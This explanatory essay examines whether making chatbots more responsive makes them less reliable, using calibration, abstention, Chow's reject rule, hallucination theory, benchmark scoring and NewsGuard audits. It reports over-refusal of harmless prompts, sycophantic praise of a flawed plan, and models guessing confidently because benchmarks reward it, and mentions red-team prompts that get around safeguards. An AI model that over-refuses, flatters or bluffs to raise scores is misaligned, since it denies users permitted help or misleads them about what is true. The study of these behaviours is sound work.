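# When more responsive AI products become less reliable

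## What does it mean to trade reliability for responsiveness?

Developers keep adjusting how readily chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude answer questions. Responsiveness is how readily a product gives a substantive answer instead of declining, delaying or asking for more information. Reliability means being right consistently, across repeated runs, rewordings and real conditions, and failing in predictable and limited ways. Most users want both, but a change that increases one sometimes reduces the other. The idea reached a general audience in September 2025, when NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), an audit by a company that rates news sources, attributed a rise in chatbots' false claims about the news to a "structural tradeoff". Judging such a claim requires defining terms, because "responsive" can describe several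 different changes and there are at least three ways to count mistakes.

### Why a chatbot can be fluent and wrong

Each of these products runs on a language model, a program trained in two main stages. In pretraining, developers train the model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. In post-training, they make its answers more helpful and less likely to include certain kinds of content. When a user asks a question, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. The system picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. It doesn't look the answer up unless the developer has added a separate step for that.

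The training text also doesn't label statements as true or false. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses this to explain why models rarely misspell words but often get obscure facts wrong. A model can learn spelling from examples because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays don't. Similarly, an algorithm can learn to tell cats from dogs in photographs, but no algorithm can learn to work out a pet's birthday from its photograph.

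A model can still produce a date, though, and a wrong date looks just like a right one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the research paper behind OpenAI's article, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. Each answer was a hallucination, which is a false statement that a model presents as fact.

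Calibration, the match between how confident a system is and how often it is right, would have helped here. When a well-calibrated system attaches 80% confidence to a batch of answers, about 80% of them are correct. Calibration doesn't require broad knowledge. In OpenAI's example, a small model with no knowledge of Māori can answer a question in Māori with "I don't know", while a model with some knowledge of it has to determine whether that is enough to answer. Calibration matters because it determines which questions a product declines. If a system's confidence were unrelated to its accuracy, a stricter threshold for answering would remove right and wrong answers at the same rate.

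Calibration is also only one part of reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) takes four parts from fields like aviation and nuclear power and applies them to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Two are predictability, which includes calibration, and a limit on how severe failures get. The other two are whether the same task gives the same outcome when we run it several times, and whether performance holds up when we rephrase the request or a tool fails (*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, 2026).

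Rabanser and colleagues' formula scores consistent outcomes very differently from ordinary accuracy. If an agent succeeds on a task with frequency *p*, its score is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that succeeds on half its runs scores 0, and one that succeeds on 90% scores 0.64. An agent that succeeds every time scores 1, but so does one that fails every time, because users can predict the outcome. A headline benchmark, meaning a standard test whose score developers publish as evidence of progress, usually reports average success and doesn't measure this consistency.

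### Four changes that go by one name

A product can become more responsive by increasing its coverage, the share of all questions that receive a substantive answer. Suppose last year's version told users to ask a pharmacist whether two common cold remedies are safe to take together, and this year's version answers yes or no. Its coverage has gone up.

An AI product can also draw on live sources. Pretraining can't tell a model whether a train line is running this morning, because the training text stops at an earlier date. That date can be well in the past even for a new product. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the newsletter writer thezvi complained that Google's model of that name, released in autumn 2026, had a knowledge cutoff of March. The usual remedy is retrieval, which means fetching documents, often from the live web, and giving them to the model before it answers. This improves timeliness,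 or how current the information in an answer is. Answering from memory and answering from search are separate skills, and Google DeepMind (2025) scores them separately. It reported that the error rate fell by 55% on search questions and 35% on memory questions between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro.

Responsiveness can also mean speed. A cook who asks a kitchen speaker how long to roast a chicken wants the answer in one second, not twenty. The time between request and answer is called latency. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, which takes time. OpenAI says that GPT-5 hallucinates less "especially when reasoning", so a developer who cuts that step to save seconds may lose some of the benefit.

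The last change is to the assistant's manner. A user pastes in a business plan with an error in the cost column, and a more agreeable assistant praises the plan without mentioning the error. This is sycophancy, which means sacrificing accuracy to agree with or flatter the user. A friendly tone isn't sycophancy by itself, and tone can be measured separately from accuracy. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs both *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall, and a test that scores 30 personality traits but not correctness.

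These four are worth separating because they can change independently. An assistant with web search might be slow and still decline half of what people ask. But the changes often arrive together, which makes before-and-after comparisons hard to interpret. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) noted that, within a year, AI makers had loosened the rules on declining and added web access, and that each change made the products better on some prompts while also spreading misinformation. If errors rise after two simultaneous changes, the total doesn't show which one to undo.

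### Two things people mean by "safe"

When a company calls its new model safer, it may mean that the model states fewer falsehoods or that it gives less help to people who want to do harm. An answer can be safe in one sense but not the other. Accurate instructions for making a poison contain no falsehoods, but they can help someone do harm. If a model mistakenly gives a worried parent the wrong dose of a children's medicine, it states a dangerous falsehood without helping anyone who wants to do harm.

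A system may decline to answer because it does not know or is not sure, which is called abstention, or because the developer's rules or the model's training treat the request as harmful or too sensitive, which is called refusal. The research literature uses these terms loosely. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, uses "abstention" for both and lists three grounds for it: nobody could answer the question as asked, the model has too little confidence in its answer, or the question or answer conflicts with human values. Under its scheme, any one of these is enough for the system to decline outright.

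A user who reads "I can't help with that" often can't tell why the model declined. Suppose a developer blocks all questions about elections because they are sensitive. The block also hides whatever the model gets wrong about elections. If the developer later has good reason to be more open and lifts the block, users will see those errors, even though the model's knowledge hasn't changed. This mix of motives fits NewsGuard's description of the older chatbots, which cited data cutoffs or the sensitivity of a topic when they declined.

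Refusals can also be mistakes. Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request, typically because it contains an alarming word. *CourtGuard* (2026) gives the example of "kill a process", which in programming means stopping a program. *XSTest* (2023) tests for over-refusal with harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and includes unsafe prompts for contrast. One configuration of Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the harmless prompts, while GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%. A model from the French company Mistral refused almost none until the testers added a standing instruction to be careful, after which it fully refused 9.6%. These models are old, but the Mistral result still shows that how often a product refuses depends partly on settings that a developer can change quickly, without retraining the model.

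### Counting right, wrong and declined

When a question has a single correct answer, an assistant can answer correctly, answer incorrectly or decline. Some tests add a "partly right" category, which the following example leaves out. In this hypothetical case, a cautious assistant declines 40 of 100 questions. Its developer considers three replacements, each of which declines only 10.

| Version | Right | Wrong | Declined | Overall error rate | Error rate among answers |
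|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 45 | 15 | 40 | 15% | 25% |
| Guesses when unsure | 55 | 35 | 10 | 35% | 39% |
| Stops over-refusing | 70 | 20 | 10 | 20% | 22% |
| Knows more | 78 | 12 | 10 | 12% | 13% |

The overall error rate is the share of all questions that the product answers wrongly, and the error rate among answers is the share of its answers that are wrong. All three replacements have 90% coverage and give more right answers than the cautious version. Both error rates are higher for the guessing version and lower for the more knowledgeable version.

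The version that stops over-refusing produces five more falsehoods per hundred questions than the cautious version, yet any given answer from it is more likely to be true. The 30 questions it newly answers are mostly ones it could have answered correctly all along. It gets only 5 of them wrong (17%), compared with 25% of the answers the cautious version was already giving. In general, if a product keeps its old answers and starts answering questions it used to decline, its overall error rate, measured across all questions asked, cannot fall. Its error rate among answers rises if the new answers are worse on average than the old ones and falls if they are better. The overall rate is the one to use for judging how many falsehoods a product puts into the world, while the rate among answers is more useful to someone deciding whether to believe a particular answer.

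The formulas behind published scores implicitly decide how to count a declined question, as *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) explains. Plain accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, treats a declined question as a wrong one, which is why OpenAI says this measure rewards guessing. A rate that counts only false answers treats declining as if it were correct. A score of right minus wrong places declining halfway between a right answer and a wrong one. Accuracy among answered questions, which *Evaluating Large Language Model with Knowledge Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering* (2025) reports as "correct given attempted", ignores declined questions, so a product could score 100% by answering one easy question and declining the rest. News audits also make this choice. The "fail rate" in NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False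 Claim Monitor* (2025) adds non-responses to false claims.

It is fairer to compare products at the same coverage. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this idea to a 1970 paper by Chow, who worked out when a classifier should reject a case, given the penalties for an error and for a rejection. Researchers now vary the confidence threshold, plot the error rate among answers at each level of coverage, and prefer the system with the lower curve.

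*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind Artificial Analysis' test, uses another denominator. It defines "hallucination rate" as wrong answers divided by all responses that weren't fully right, including partly right and declined answers. The rate measures how often a model gives a false answer when it fails to give the right one. On the invented figures, the cautious version scores 27% and the version that knows more scores 55%, so the best product in the table looks about twice as bad as the one it replaces. The measure is useful for studying overconfidence, but it is often confused with the chance that an answer is false, and news reports often don't make the difference clear.

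Real products show gaps as large as the invented ones. On SimpleQA, a quiz of short factual questions, OpenAI reports that gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and declined 52%, while the older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and declined 1%. A ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini first for its two extra right answers per hundred questions, even though it also gave 49 more wrong ones. Because these are two different models, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of declining to answer.

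Tom's Hardware's *Google Gemini 4 Argon* reports a closer contest on an earlier version of AA-Omniscience. Argon got 51% right with a hallucination rate of 15%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 63% right with a rate of 51%. That works out to about 7 wrong answers per hundred questions for Argon and about 19 for Astra, so right minus wrong is about 44 for both. Despite the tie, a hospital would have good reason to pick Argon because it gives fewer wrong answers, while a pub quiz team would have good reason to pick Astra because it gets more questions right.

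### Forced and chosen trade-offs

A trade-off between responsiveness and reliability is forced if no available design improves both, and chosen if a better design exists but the developer didn't use it. The trade-off is forced only for products on what economists call the Pareto frontier, the set of designs that can't be improved in one respect without getting worse in another. In the invented table, a developer who ships the guessing version when the version with more knowledge is ready has chosen the extra errors.

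There are serious theoretical arguments that language models cannot avoid some errors. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) argues that a model which predicts text well will hallucinate at some rate even if its training text contains no factual errors. Kalai and colleagues extend this result and expect a model to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong if 20% of the birthdays in its training text appear there only once. They also cite work showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training text must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

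But the birthday result concerns the model after pretraining, before developers have done anything to make it decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors. OpenAI correctly concludes that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain, but a product that abstains more answers less. The trade-off seems unavoidable only in a fairly narrow sense. If what the model knows and how well its confidence separates good guesses from bad ones stay fixed, lowering the bar for answering will eventually add errors, but developers can work on both.

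Google apparently did so within a few months. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported a hallucination rate of 88% for that model, and The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported that its successor's rate was 38 points lower. Artificial Analysis listed nearly the same accuracy for both, 56% for the older model and 55% for the newer. Wrong answers therefore fell from roughly 39 per hundred questions to roughly 23, while right answers fell by about one. This means that about two-fifths of the older model's errors on this test came with almost no extra right answers. It is harder to say whether Google chose those errors, because that depends on whether it already had the better method when it released the older model.

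Whether the trade-off is forced also depends on which designs count as available. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) describes developers as chasing a Pareto frontier of cost and intelligence, and the comparison here should include both cost and latency. A design that checks every answer against three sources might produce more right answers and fewer wrong ones, but still be too slow for the cook with wet hands. The trade-off is forced for that user, but a developer who leaves out the checks for a lawyer who can wait a minute has chosen it.

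## Why can answering more questions produce more wrong answers?

A product that can decline to answer needs a rule for when to do so. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) works out the best rule for pattern-recognition systems, which sort inputs into categories. For example, a machine that reads handwritten postcodes can either send an envelope to the town it has read or pass it to a clerk. The clerk's time costs money, but a letter sent to the wrong town costs more, so the machine should pass on the envelopes it is likely to misread. The same reasoning applies to a chatbot. If it starts answering the questions it is least sure of instead of declining them, it will give more wrong answers, because those are the questions it is more likely to get wrong.

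### The cost of declining

How unsure a system should be before it declines depends on what each outcome costs. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* gives Chow's rule in that form: decline when the expected cost of answering is higher than the cost of declining. Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs *w* and declining costs *d*. If the system has a probability *p* of being right, answering has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*w*. This is lower than *d* whenever

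*p* > 1 − *d*/*w*

If a wrong answer is four times as bad as no answer, the system should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. If a wrong answer is twenty times as bad, the threshold rises to 95%. If no answer is as bad as a wrong one, the threshold falls to zero and the system should answer every question.

The loss from declining to answer, *d*, is sometimes large. Someone who gets no answer about a medicine might ring a pharmacist, but might also guess. A developer might also decide that unanswered questions drive customers away, which in effect raises *d*. The threshold then drops, and both coverage and the number of wrong answers rise, even though the model hasn't changed.

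### Why the extra answers are worse

Suppose a well-calibrated assistant receives 100 questions. It is 95% sure of its answer to 40 of them, 80% sure on 20, 50% sure on another 20 and only 10% sure on the last 20. How many questions it answers, and how many it gets wrong, depends on how confident the developer requires it to be before answering.

| Lowest confidence at which it answers | Coverage | Right | Wrong | Error rate among answers |
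|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40% | 38 | 2 | 5% |
| 80% | 60% | 54 | 6 | 10% |
| 50% | 80% | 64 | 16 | 20% |
| 10% | 100% | 66 | 34 | 34% |

On a set of 100 questions, going from 40% to 60% coverage adds 16 right answers and 4 wrong ones, while going from 80% to 100% adds 2 right answers and 18 wrong ones. The assistant hasn't become worse at anything, but when the developer lowers the threshold, it begins to answer the questions it was worst at, which it had previously declined.

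Researchers call the graph of the last column against coverage a risk-coverage curve. Chow showed that, under the best rule, the error rate is determined by how often the system declines. When confidence is accurate, the chance of a wrong answer at the threshold is known. Lowering the threshold from 80% to 50% adds 20 questions, each with a 50% chance of a wrong answer, so the developer can expect 10 more errors before checking any answers.

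The curve slopes upward because this assistant declines the questions where its confidence is lowest. A product that refuses too often also declines questions it could answer well, so letting it answer those adds few errors.

### Moving along the curve and shifting it

Changing the threshold moves a product along its curve. To answer more questions at the same error rate, the developer needs a different curve, which requires either a model that knows more or a better way to tell its good answers from its bad ones.

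Calibration can lower the curve of errors against questions answered, but only when it changes how the system ranks the questions. Suppose a system claims 99% confidence when it is right 80% of the time, and exaggerates its other confidence scores without changing their order. Correcting the scores leaves the ranking and the curve unchanged, though a developer who asks for 95% confidence now gets it. But if the system exaggerates only its confidence about law, it will offer weak legal guesses before geography answers that are more likely to be right. Correcting the legal scores changes the order and lowers the curve. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* similarly argued that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities are wrong. It proposed a separate threshold for each class, which gave better results on remote-sensing images.

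Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, measured a shift of this kind while holding the answers fixed. Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, produced one candidate answer to each of 2,000 trivia questions, and a separate check decided whether to release it. The baseline check asked the original model whether its answer was true and calibrated the result. The alternative was a selector trained on 8,000 examples of the model's right and wrong answers. Averaged over two confidence thresholds, the selector raised the share of questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the error rate among those answers from 23.0% to 14.5%.

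Multiplying those figures gives about 4.6 wrong answers per hundred questions with the baseline and 4.5 with the selector, while right answers rose from about 16 to 26. The system therefore answered about 50% more questions without giving more wrong answers, although the model writing the answers had no added knowledge. On NQ-Open, another set of factual questions, the selector beat the baseline but still scored worse than a system that declined every question. A confidence check that works on one kind of question may let through too many wrong answers on another, and a developer can't tell in advance what users will ask.

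### Why pretraining leaves errors behind

Chow's rule takes the system's probabilities as given. Kalai and colleagues ask why language models produce falsehoods, and why they keep doing so when they could decline to answer.

Their argument about pretraining compares writing statements with marking them. Imagine a true-or-false quiz in which half the statements are true ones drawn from the training text and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. The language model can mark this quiz. If it gives a statement a probability above a certain line, we count that as a mark of "valid", and otherwise as "false". The line is 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods. Their theorem then says:

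error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when marking − |V|/|E| − δ

|V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is at that line. The proof is short enough to follow in words.

1. Suppose the marking passes 30% of the falsehoods. Each of them has a probability above 1/|E|, so together they make up more than 30% of what the model writes.
2. Suppose the marking also fails 30% of the true statements. Then 30% of the training text lies below the line, and a calibrated model puts the same share of its own writing there. Valid statements can fill very little of that space, because they are few and each has a tiny probability. Nearly all of it must be false.
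3. Falsehoods and true statements each make up half the quiz, so adding the two shares gives twice the marking error rate.

The corrections can be small, as with birthdays. For each person there are 364 wrong dates and only two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so the ratio of valid responses to errors, |V|/|E|, is about 0.5%.

Ordinary pretraining tends to keep the calibration term, δ, small. If a model gave its more probable statements too much or too little weight overall, scaling them all up or down would improve its predictions, so training tends to remove the imbalance. A model that always outputs "I don't know" escapes the bound only because it matches the training text very poorly, which makes δ large.

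Kalai and colleagues use a method from Alan Turing to estimate how many patternless facts, such as birthdays, a model has missed. If 20 of a birdwatcher's last 100 sightings were of species that appeared only once, the next bird has roughly a 20% chance of being a species not yet on the list. Similarly, the share of birthdays that appear only once in the training text indicates how much the text leaves out. Their 20% figure for birthday errors comes from this estimate. Their full formula subtracts a few terms for chance and calibration, which brings the guaranteed minimum error rate to about 18% for a perfectly calibrated model with 100 million training examples. They also describe a calibrated method with an error rate close to 20%, so the bound is close to the lowest rate a calibrated model can achieve.

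All this assumes error-free training text, but real text contains mistakes that cause further errors. A model can also fail where there is a clear pattern. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time, though there is only one. The model receives text in chunks of several letters, which makes individual letters harder to count.

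During post-training, developers can teach the model to decline questions. Santosh Vempala, who wrote the paper with Kalai and colleagues, pointed out in a talk that post-training reduced hallucinations in OpenAI's GPT-4 but also made it less well calibrated. This is a problem for a product that uses the model's confidence to decide when to answer, because Chow's rule requires accurate probabilities.

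### Why right-or-wrong grading favours guessing

Developers judge post-trained models largely by benchmarks, and most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Guessing therefore scores higher on average however small *p* is, even for a random birthday, where the chance is 1 in 365. In Chow's terms, the grading penalizes declining exactly as much as being wrong, so the confidence threshold for answering falls to zero. The invented assistant gets its highest mark, 66, by answering everything, although 18 of its last 20 answers are wrong.

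Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks and found that nine grade this way and give no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

They propose adding an instruction to each question that states a confidence target, *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The expected score for answering is then

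*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Answering is better than declining if this is above zero. Multiplying by 1 − *t* gives *p*(1 − *t*) − (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* − *t*, so answering is better exactly when *p* is greater than *t*.

This is Chow's rule applied to an exam. Compared with a right answer, declining loses 1 point and a wrong answer loses 1/(1 − *t*), so *d*/*w* is 1 − *t* and the threshold is *t*. Compared with declining, the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at *t* = 0.5, 3 points at *t* = 0.75 and 9 points at *t* = 0.9. (The paper prints 2 for *t* = 0.75, but its formula gives 3.) At *t* = 0 there is no penalty, so the score is plain accuracy.

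The rule gives the right policy for the invented assistant. At *t* = 0.75, the four rows of its table score 32, 36, 16 and −36. The highest score, 36, comes from answering every question the assistant is at least 80% sure of and declining the rest.

Negative marking is an old idea, and the paper cites past versions of the American SAT and several Indian entrance exams that used it. The newer part of the proposal is to state a confidence target in each question, including in mainstream benchmarks like the coding test SWE-bench as well as special tests for hallucination. If the penalty for wrong answers is hidden, a cautious model outscores a bold one only when the penalty happens to be high. With a stated target, the same model can give its best guess at 0 and answer only when it is confident at 0.9. Testers can then run the same questions at several targets and check whether the model adjusts,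 which Kalai and colleagues call behavioural calibration.

### Scoring two OpenAI models both ways

The SimpleQA results that Kalai and colleagues cite show how much the scoring matters. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question, while gpt-5-thinking-mini declined about half. The scores below are points per hundred questions.

| Measure | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 24 | 22 |
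| Score at *t* = 0.5 | 24 − 75 = −51 | 22 − 26 = −4 |
| Score at *t* = 0.75 | 24 − 225 = −201 | 22 − 78 = −56 |
| Error rate among answers | 75/99 = 76% | 26/48 = 54% |

o4-mini is slightly ahead on accuracy but far behind once wrong answers carry any serious penalty. The order flips at a target of about 4%, so o4-mini is the better choice only for someone who thinks the harm from a wrong answer is less than a twentieth of the benefit from a right one. That view might suit a person collecting ideas to check later, but hardly anyone who plans to act on the answer.

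Both models still score below 0 at either target, so a program that declined every question would beat them. When gpt-5-thinking-mini did answer, it was right 46% of the time, so it answered too readily for a user who wants answers that are right more often than not. The penalty is a little unfair to both models because they didn't know about it when they answered, and they might have declined more questions if they had.

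This comparison involves two different models, so some of gpt-5-thinking-mini's 49 fewer errors may come from better knowledge rather than from declining 51 more questions. For the same reason, the difference of 2 right answers may not show how many were lost by declining. An experiment that isolated the effect would run one model at several thresholds for answering, or hold its answers fixed and vary only which ones it releases, as Terven and colleagues did.

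### Do the most accurate models also abstain well?

The AA-Omniscience benchmark tests current models and penalizes wrong answers. Jackson and colleagues drew its original 6,000 questions from academic and industry sources on 42 topics. The score is right answers minus wrong answers, which is the confidence-target rule at *t* = 0.5, and it ranges from −100 to 100 (Artificial Analysis, 2025).

Scores have risen quickly. In November 2025 the best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8, and only two others scored above zero, so nearly every model tested gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones. By autumn 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the original version of the test with 44, according to the leaderboard from Jackson and colleagues.

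In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced that version with v1.1, which has 3,000 questions, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company removed questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on v1.1 and its scores can't be compared with the earlier ones. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads the new table with 54, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46.

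Fable 5.1 is the most accurate model on the new version, with 68% right. Its net score is 46, so it must get about 22% wrong, meaning it gives a wrong answer to more than two-thirds of the questions it doesn't get right. Carbon's net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it gets about 59% right and 5% wrong. Fable therefore gives about nine more right answers per hundred questions than Carbon, and about seventeen more wrong ones. If we raise the target to *t* = 0.75, Carbon scores about 45 and Fable about 2. Fable scores higher than Carbon only for users whose target is below about 0.35.

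The same thing happened earlier in 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Jackson and colleagues reported that it had the highest accuracy on the older version of the test, at 57%, but its net score of 20 put it behind Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 33. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* reported that when GPT-5.5 lacked the right answer, it gave a wrong one 86% of the time, compared with hallucination rates of 50% for the Gemini model and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7.

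So the most accurate models don't reliably abstain well. General ability is also a poor guide to how well a model abstains. In 2025 The Decoder noted that MiniMax M2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b did well on a broad index of intelligence but poorly on AA-Omniscience because they hallucinated often. But a model can be both accurate and good at abstaining. Carbon gives few false answers, and its 59% accuracy isn't far below the top score.

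A low hallucination rate doesn't prove much by itself. In the last table for the original version, Jackson and colleagues listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that wasn't near the top for accuracy. A model can get a rate that low by declining to answer almost every question. The test also covers only part of what a product does. Each model answers each question without web search and only once, so the test can't show whether a model would decline the same question if asked again.

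### Objections to the argument about guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are not inevitable. As a counterexample, they describe a program that connects a calculator to a database of fixed questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and never hallucinates because it outputs "I don't know" to everything else. They are responding to writers who think hallucinations are inevitable and reject the idea that better grading could solve the problem. One example they cite is a 2024 *Scientific American* article headed "AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating".

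But such a program answers almost no questions, and few of the people who call hallucinations inevitable have one like it in mind. Kalai and colleagues themselves say that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions cannot be answered.

In practice, changing the scores may not change the models. Terven and colleagues point out that penalties give a model an incentive to decline when unsure, but don't give it knowledge of how likely it is to be right. Besides building their selector, they trained Qwen3-14B itself with penalties for wrong answers. In some runs the penalty followed the target stated in the question, and in others it stayed fixed at the level for 0.75 regardless of the stated target. They found no consistent gain from matching the penalty to the stated target, a result that bears directly on the proposal to state a target in each question.

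That result weakens the proposal only a little. Each run used 504 training questions and one small model, and three repeats per variant would miss a modest effect. The paper also cites earlier work, TruthRL, that reported gains from giving different rewards for right answers, abstentions and errors, using other data and settings. The experiment does show that a developer can't assume a better scoring rule will be enough.

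The evidence that public leaderboards shape how products behave is also weaker than the evidence that scoring rewards guessing. Vempala described the work of Kalai and colleagues as "entirely theoretical", and OpenAI acknowledges in its article that "evaluations themselves do not directly cause hallucinations". The mathematics proves that guessing maximises a right-or-wrong score, but it doesn't measure how hard developers try to raise that score or how much of a model's guessing results from those efforts. OpenAI's own example suggests that developers can resist the pressure, because it released gpt-5-thinking-mini, which declined to answer about half the SimpleQA questions, while accuracy still dominated the leaderboards.

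Kalai and colleagues argue that a few hallucination tests can't outweigh the many benchmarks that reward guessing. Since then, at least one headline score has changed to include such a test. In version 5.0.1 of its Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis gives 10% of the weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to avoiding hallucinations on it. For Fable 5.1, with about 22 wrong answers and 10 declined or partly right per hundred questions, turning one wrong answer into "I don't know" would raise the index by about 0.16 points. Turning one "I don't know" into a right answer would add nothing and might lower the index slightly. A right answer leaves fewer questions that the model failed on, so its existing errors become a larger share of them, which offsets the gain in accuracy. Developers who tuned a model to this index would have a reason to make it decline more, but not always on the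 questions where declining helps users.

Most of the index still counts only right answers, so a model loses nothing by guessing. One example is HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 difficult questions that carries 10% of the index's weight.

Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that sorting responses into right, wrong and "I don't know" leaves out a lot. The scheme counts a birthday that is one day off the same as a fatal dosing error, and a biography with one false sentence the same as one with twenty. It doesn't account for a user who asks about phones, means landlines and gets an answer about mobiles. It also has no natural category for partial knowledge. If a model was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and replied "sometime in autumn", the answer would be true and might be enough for the user, but a grader looking for a date would have to mark it as either wrong or a refusal to answer.

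## Did chatbots get worse at news when they stopped declining to answer?

The claim that chatbots became less reliable by becoming more responsive rests largely on one comparison. In August 2024, NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on false claims in the news. They repeated the claims in 18% of their responses and declined to answer in 31%. A year later, the current versions of the same ten products repeated false claims 35% of the time and never declined. NewsGuard concluded that the push to make chatbots more responsive and timely had made them more likely to spread propaganda. That may be partly true, but NewsGuard's own results for the months in between don't fit that explanation well, and a larger study by public broadcasters found that answers improved while refusals became rarer.

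### How NewsGuard runs its audits

In each round, NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* tests chatbots on about ten false claims from NewsGuard's own catalogue, on politics, health, international affairs and companies. According to its methodology page, analysts put each claim to every chatbot in three ways. The first is a neutral question from an "innocent user". The second is a leading prompt that assumes the claim is true and requests more details. The third is from a "malign actor" trying to get the chatbot to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around its safeguards. Ten claims therefore produce 30 responses per chatbot, or 300 in a round with ten chatbots.

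Suppose the false claim is that a mayor has secretly sold the town's reservoir. The neutral prompt might be "Did the mayor sell the reservoir?", the leading prompt "How much did the mayor get for the reservoir?", and the malign prompt "Write a news article about the mayor's secret sale of the reservoir." The analyst marks the response as a debunk if it refutes the claim. If it repeats the claim, even with a note urging caution, it counts as misinformation. It counts as a non-response if the chatbot says it lacks the context to judge or can't answer.

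NewsGuard treats a non-response as a failure, whether the chatbot was unsure or the developer had blocked the topic. This makes sense for the neutral prompt, where the user didn't get an answer, but less sense for the malign one, where a chatbot that simply refuses to write the fake article has arguably done the right thing.

Every claim in NewsGuard's test is false, so the test can't catch a chatbot that denies true stories. A chatbot that called every story a hoax would get a perfect score. Real products do sometimes deny true stories. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study that the European Broadcasting Union ran with its member broadcasters, describes one case. Testers asked Gemini why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, and it replied that they hadn't been and that the user might be thinking of a science-fiction film. Two astronauts had just spent nine months on the International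 Space Station instead of the planned eight days.

The 35% figure is also not the chance that an ordinary answer about the news is false, because questions with a false premise are unusually hard. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers asked chatbots multiple-choice questions about BBC stories published the same day. Four leading models answered 88% to 96% correctly. When the researchers added one wrong detail to each question, accuracy fell to 70% for Grok 4 and 19% for GPT-5.

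### August 2024 against August 2025

NewsGuard's *August 2024 -- AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2024) found that chatbots repeated false claims 18% of the time, declined to answer 31% of the time and debunked the claims 51% of the time. In August 2025, the share of declined answers fell to 0%, while the share repeating false claims rose to 35% and the share debunking them rose to 65%.

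The share of prompts that chatbots answered wrongly nearly doubled, as NewsGuard's headline said, but the share of their answers that were wrong rose by only about a third. In 2024, the chatbots answered 69% of the prompts and got 18% of all prompts wrong, so 26% of their answers were wrong. In 2025, they answered every prompt and got 35% wrong.

The chatbots got better by NewsGuard's usual measure. Their fail rate, which counts non-responses as well as false claims, fell from 49% to 35%. NewsGuard (2025) acknowledged the fall in a press release with "average fail rate doubles" in its headline, and explained that the older rate was higher only because the chatbots had been cautious. That is a good reason to report false claims separately, but it also means that NewsGuard had counted caution as failure for a year before it described the loss of caution as a problem.

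Whether the August 2024 results were better than those from the later August round depends on how much worse a false answer is than no answer. The later round had 14 more debunks and 17 more false answers per hundred prompts, so the 2024 results were better if a false answer does at least as much harm as a debunk does good.

To estimate what happened to the prompts that the chatbots used to decline, we have to assume that their answers to everything else stayed the same. On that assumption, 17 of the 31 newly answered points became false claims and 14 became debunks. The new answers would then have an error rate of 55%, compared with 26% for the old ones, as we would expect from a risk-coverage curve.

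But this sum is only an illustration. NewsGuard used different claims in the two rounds, so nobody observed a chatbot decline a question one year and answer it the next. Developers had also changed the models behind the products and given more of the products web access. Axios reported that none of the ten companies responded to NewsGuard's request for comment, so there is no developer's account of what changed.

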